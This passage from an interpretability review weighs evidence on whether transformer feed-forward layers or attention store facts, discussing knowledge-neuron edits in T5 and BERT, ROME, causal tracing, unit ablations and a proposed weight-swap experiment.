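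Editing knowledge neurons has worked less well on T5. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites tests of this method on T5-XL, a version with about 3 billion parameters. The edits produced the intended answer for 22.51% of facts in one dataset and 47.86% in another. On GPT-J, the rates were 11.34% and 1.66%.

### What a successful edit shows

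Even an edit that always works may say little about where the old fact was. The new units in T5 provide a clear example, because they sit in the last decoder layer, just before the output. To replace a wrong answer, Dai, Jiang and colleagues took the unit with the highest activation $w$ and added a multiple of the difference between two output embeddings to its value vector:

$$v \leftarrow v + \lambda\,(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})$$

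With $\lambda = 0.07$, this succeeded for 98.5% of 67 questions and changed 2.7% of the answers to other questions. For example, it made T5 answer "Kentucky" instead of "Tennessee" when asked where KFC gets its chicken.

Ignoring the final normalisation, the logit of the new answer gains on that of the old one by

$$w \lambda\, \lVert e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

The original value vector $v$ doesn't appear in this expression, so the edit would work equally well if $v$ had contained random numbers, provided that the unit was active. The low rate of side effects shows that different questions strongly activate different units.

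The same applies to BERT, where the researchers added eight times the new answer's embedding to the value vectors. Random units are a weak control for that edit because a unit with near-zero activation contributes almost nothing, whatever its value vector contains. A fairer control would be units that are equally active on the prompt but have low attribution scores.

Hase and colleagues tested the link between location and editing more systematically. They compared causal tracing with edits at nine layers of GPT-J and found almost no relation between the two. They measured the success of an edit by how much of the possible gain in the false answer's probability it achieved:

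$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

If an edit raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.97, the score is about 0.97. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Scores this high leave little variation for tracing to predict, which probably explains part of the result.

Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other editing methods and four other goals. They tried to erase the true answer, to strengthen it, to bring back the answer the model gives when noise corrupts the subject, and to make the model give the true answer despite the noise. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most with the last goal, which resembles tracing.

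They propose that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, so an edit to another layer can override what the model has accumulated. Their experiments traced and edited only feed-forward layers, so the results are evidence against using edits to find a fact, but not against the view that feed-forward layers store it.

### Grammar, routing and other objections

Niu and colleagues object that the search for knowledge neurons finds units for grammar as easily as units for facts. They applied it to BERT's choice between words such as "this" and "these" in 283 determiner-noun pairs. The search identified one hidden unit in 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and another in every pair with "these" or "those". The units for grammar were in the same upper layers as those for facts, and the search found about as few of them.

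Setting the plural unit to zero made plural words less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, though that word is grammatical before a singular noun and is only more common before plurals. The unit seems to track which words occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Suppressing such units changed BERT's preferred word in at most 5.2% of cases.

The researchers found similar limits when they used ROME, Meng and colleagues' method, to edit feed-forward weights in GPT-2 XL. After they edited the model to name Rome as the capital of Canada, it completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After they edited it to recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of token expression rather than knowledge.

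This disagreement is partly about what "knowledge" means. A closed-book model can answer "Tokyo" from a pattern that links "Japan" and "capital" to that word, even if it can't use the pattern in reverse. If the weights encode that pattern, they store the answer in the sense that matters for exact match. The failed reversals might only mean that the model stores the two directions separately and that the edit changed one of them. BART couldn't answer questions about passages it could recite, which also suggests that stored facts can depend on the form of the prompt.

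*Darkness Visible* (2026) objects more strongly, arguing that knowledge neurons route information rather than store it. It repeats the attribution method on 20 prompts, in layer 11 of a model with 3,072 hidden units per layer. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring units for a prompt belonged to a group of 27 that the paper had already identified as routing units, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight units appeared in 16–19 of the 20 prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Setting the top 20 units to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points, while removing attention heads lowered it by 1.4. The paper concludes that facts arrive through attention.

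If that layer stored each fact separately, the same units would be unlikely to recur across facts. But the test covers one layer and few prompts, and earlier layers could have supplied the information that attention carried. The rise of 8.0 points is also odd, because under the score's formula, removing a single unit with a positive score should lower the probability. Either the units interact strongly or the ranking included units with large negative scores. The repeated units also differ from the result in BERT, where facts with different relations shared almost no units.

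Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, chose which units to remove without using gradients. They removed the feed-forward units whose keys were most similar to the embedding of "CEO" from decoder-only models, then asked the models for the chief executives of S&P 500 companies. As controls, they also asked for national capitals and tried removing the same number of random units. The table shows accuracy after removing 2% of the units.

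| Model | CEOs, "CEO" units removed | CEOs, random units removed | Capitals, "CEO" units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 355 million | 41.38 | 83.12 | 88.43 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 7.23 | 86.63 | 100.00 |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 13.60 | 75.88 | 70.78 |
| Bloom, 176 billion | 15.00 | 87.31 | 99.23 |

The scores are probably relative to those of the intact model, since even the small GPT-2 stays near 98% when it loses 0.1% of its units at random. The damage is highly specific to chief executives in OPT and Bloom, but also affects capitals in GPT-NeoX.

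The experiments that removed T5's components had no control of this kind. A key close to "CEO" may only detect that the question asks for a chief executive, while the names are stored elsewhere. Testing this would require looking for units that matter for one company's chief executive but not for another's.

### Selection by attention and supply by feed-forward layers

Many of these results make sense if attention controls which information reaches the feed-forward layers and those layers supply the answer. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how the two work together in GPT-2 Medium. They removed connections between components one at a time and kept those that affected the answer. With less than 10% of its connections, the model retained over 70% of its performance on the facts used to choose them, where an answer counted as right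 if it was among the top ten tokens. The remaining circuits contained both attention heads and feed-forward layers. When they used ROME to edit a fact in a feed-forward layer, later attention heads carried the new information to the last token.

A network of this kind could store every fact in its feed-forward layers and still produce the same results as T5. Suppose ten such layers each add 0.8 points to the score for "Tokyo" when an attention head passes them "Japan", and "London" always scores 3. Removing any one layer lowers the score for "Tokyo" from 8 to 7.2, which is still well above the score for "London".

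Now add noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ to all ten outputs. If the output embeddings of the two cities have length 1 and are perpendicular, the gap between their scores varies with a standard deviation of

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{2} \times \sqrt{10} \approx 2.24$$

The lead is 5 points, so the answer changes in only about 1.3% of draws. But in the earlier example of a head choosing between two tokens, the same noise in the query reversed the choice in about 23% of draws. If that happens here, all ten layers lose their input together. The queries look far more important, although they contain nothing about Tokyo.

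The table compares this account with two others. In one, attention weights store the facts and feed-forward layers only help to route them. In the other, both store facts.

| Result | Feed-forward layers store, attention selects | Attention stores, feed-forward layers route | Both store |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5's feed-forward layers tolerate noise | Fits if the stored facts are redundant or the noise is relatively small | Fits | Fits |
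| Different relations use different hidden units in BERT | Fits | Fits only if routing differs by relation | Fits |
| New feed-forward units help T5 answer biomedical questions | Fits | Fits only if the units improved access to facts T5 already had | Fits |
| Removing "CEO" units mainly harms answers about chief executives | Fits | Fits if the units recognise the relation | Fits |
| The same units score highest for unrelated facts in *Darkness Visible* | Fits only if other layers store the facts | Fits | Fits |
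| Cross-attention most often produces the answer in mT5 | Fits if the encoder had already supplied it | Fits | Fits |

The third account fits every row partly because it rules out little. It also has some direct support, since Geva and colleagues found mappings from subjects to answers in the weights of attention heads. The claim that T5's feed-forward layers store no facts has the weakest support, because redundant storage would also produce small gradients and resistance to noise. But the successful edits and added units don't show that these layers are the only store.

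Swapping weights between models would distinguish the accounts better than adding more noise. An experimenter could fine-tune two copies of the same T5 checkpoint on conflicting facts about an invented town, so that one copy learns that the town is in Peru and the other that it is in Norway. Swapping only the feed-forward weights, and separately only the attention weights, would show which swap, if either, exchanges the copies' answers. The result would directly apply only to facts learned in fine-tuning. Testing facts learned in pre-training would require two models that started from the same weights and were trained on texts that differed only in those facts.
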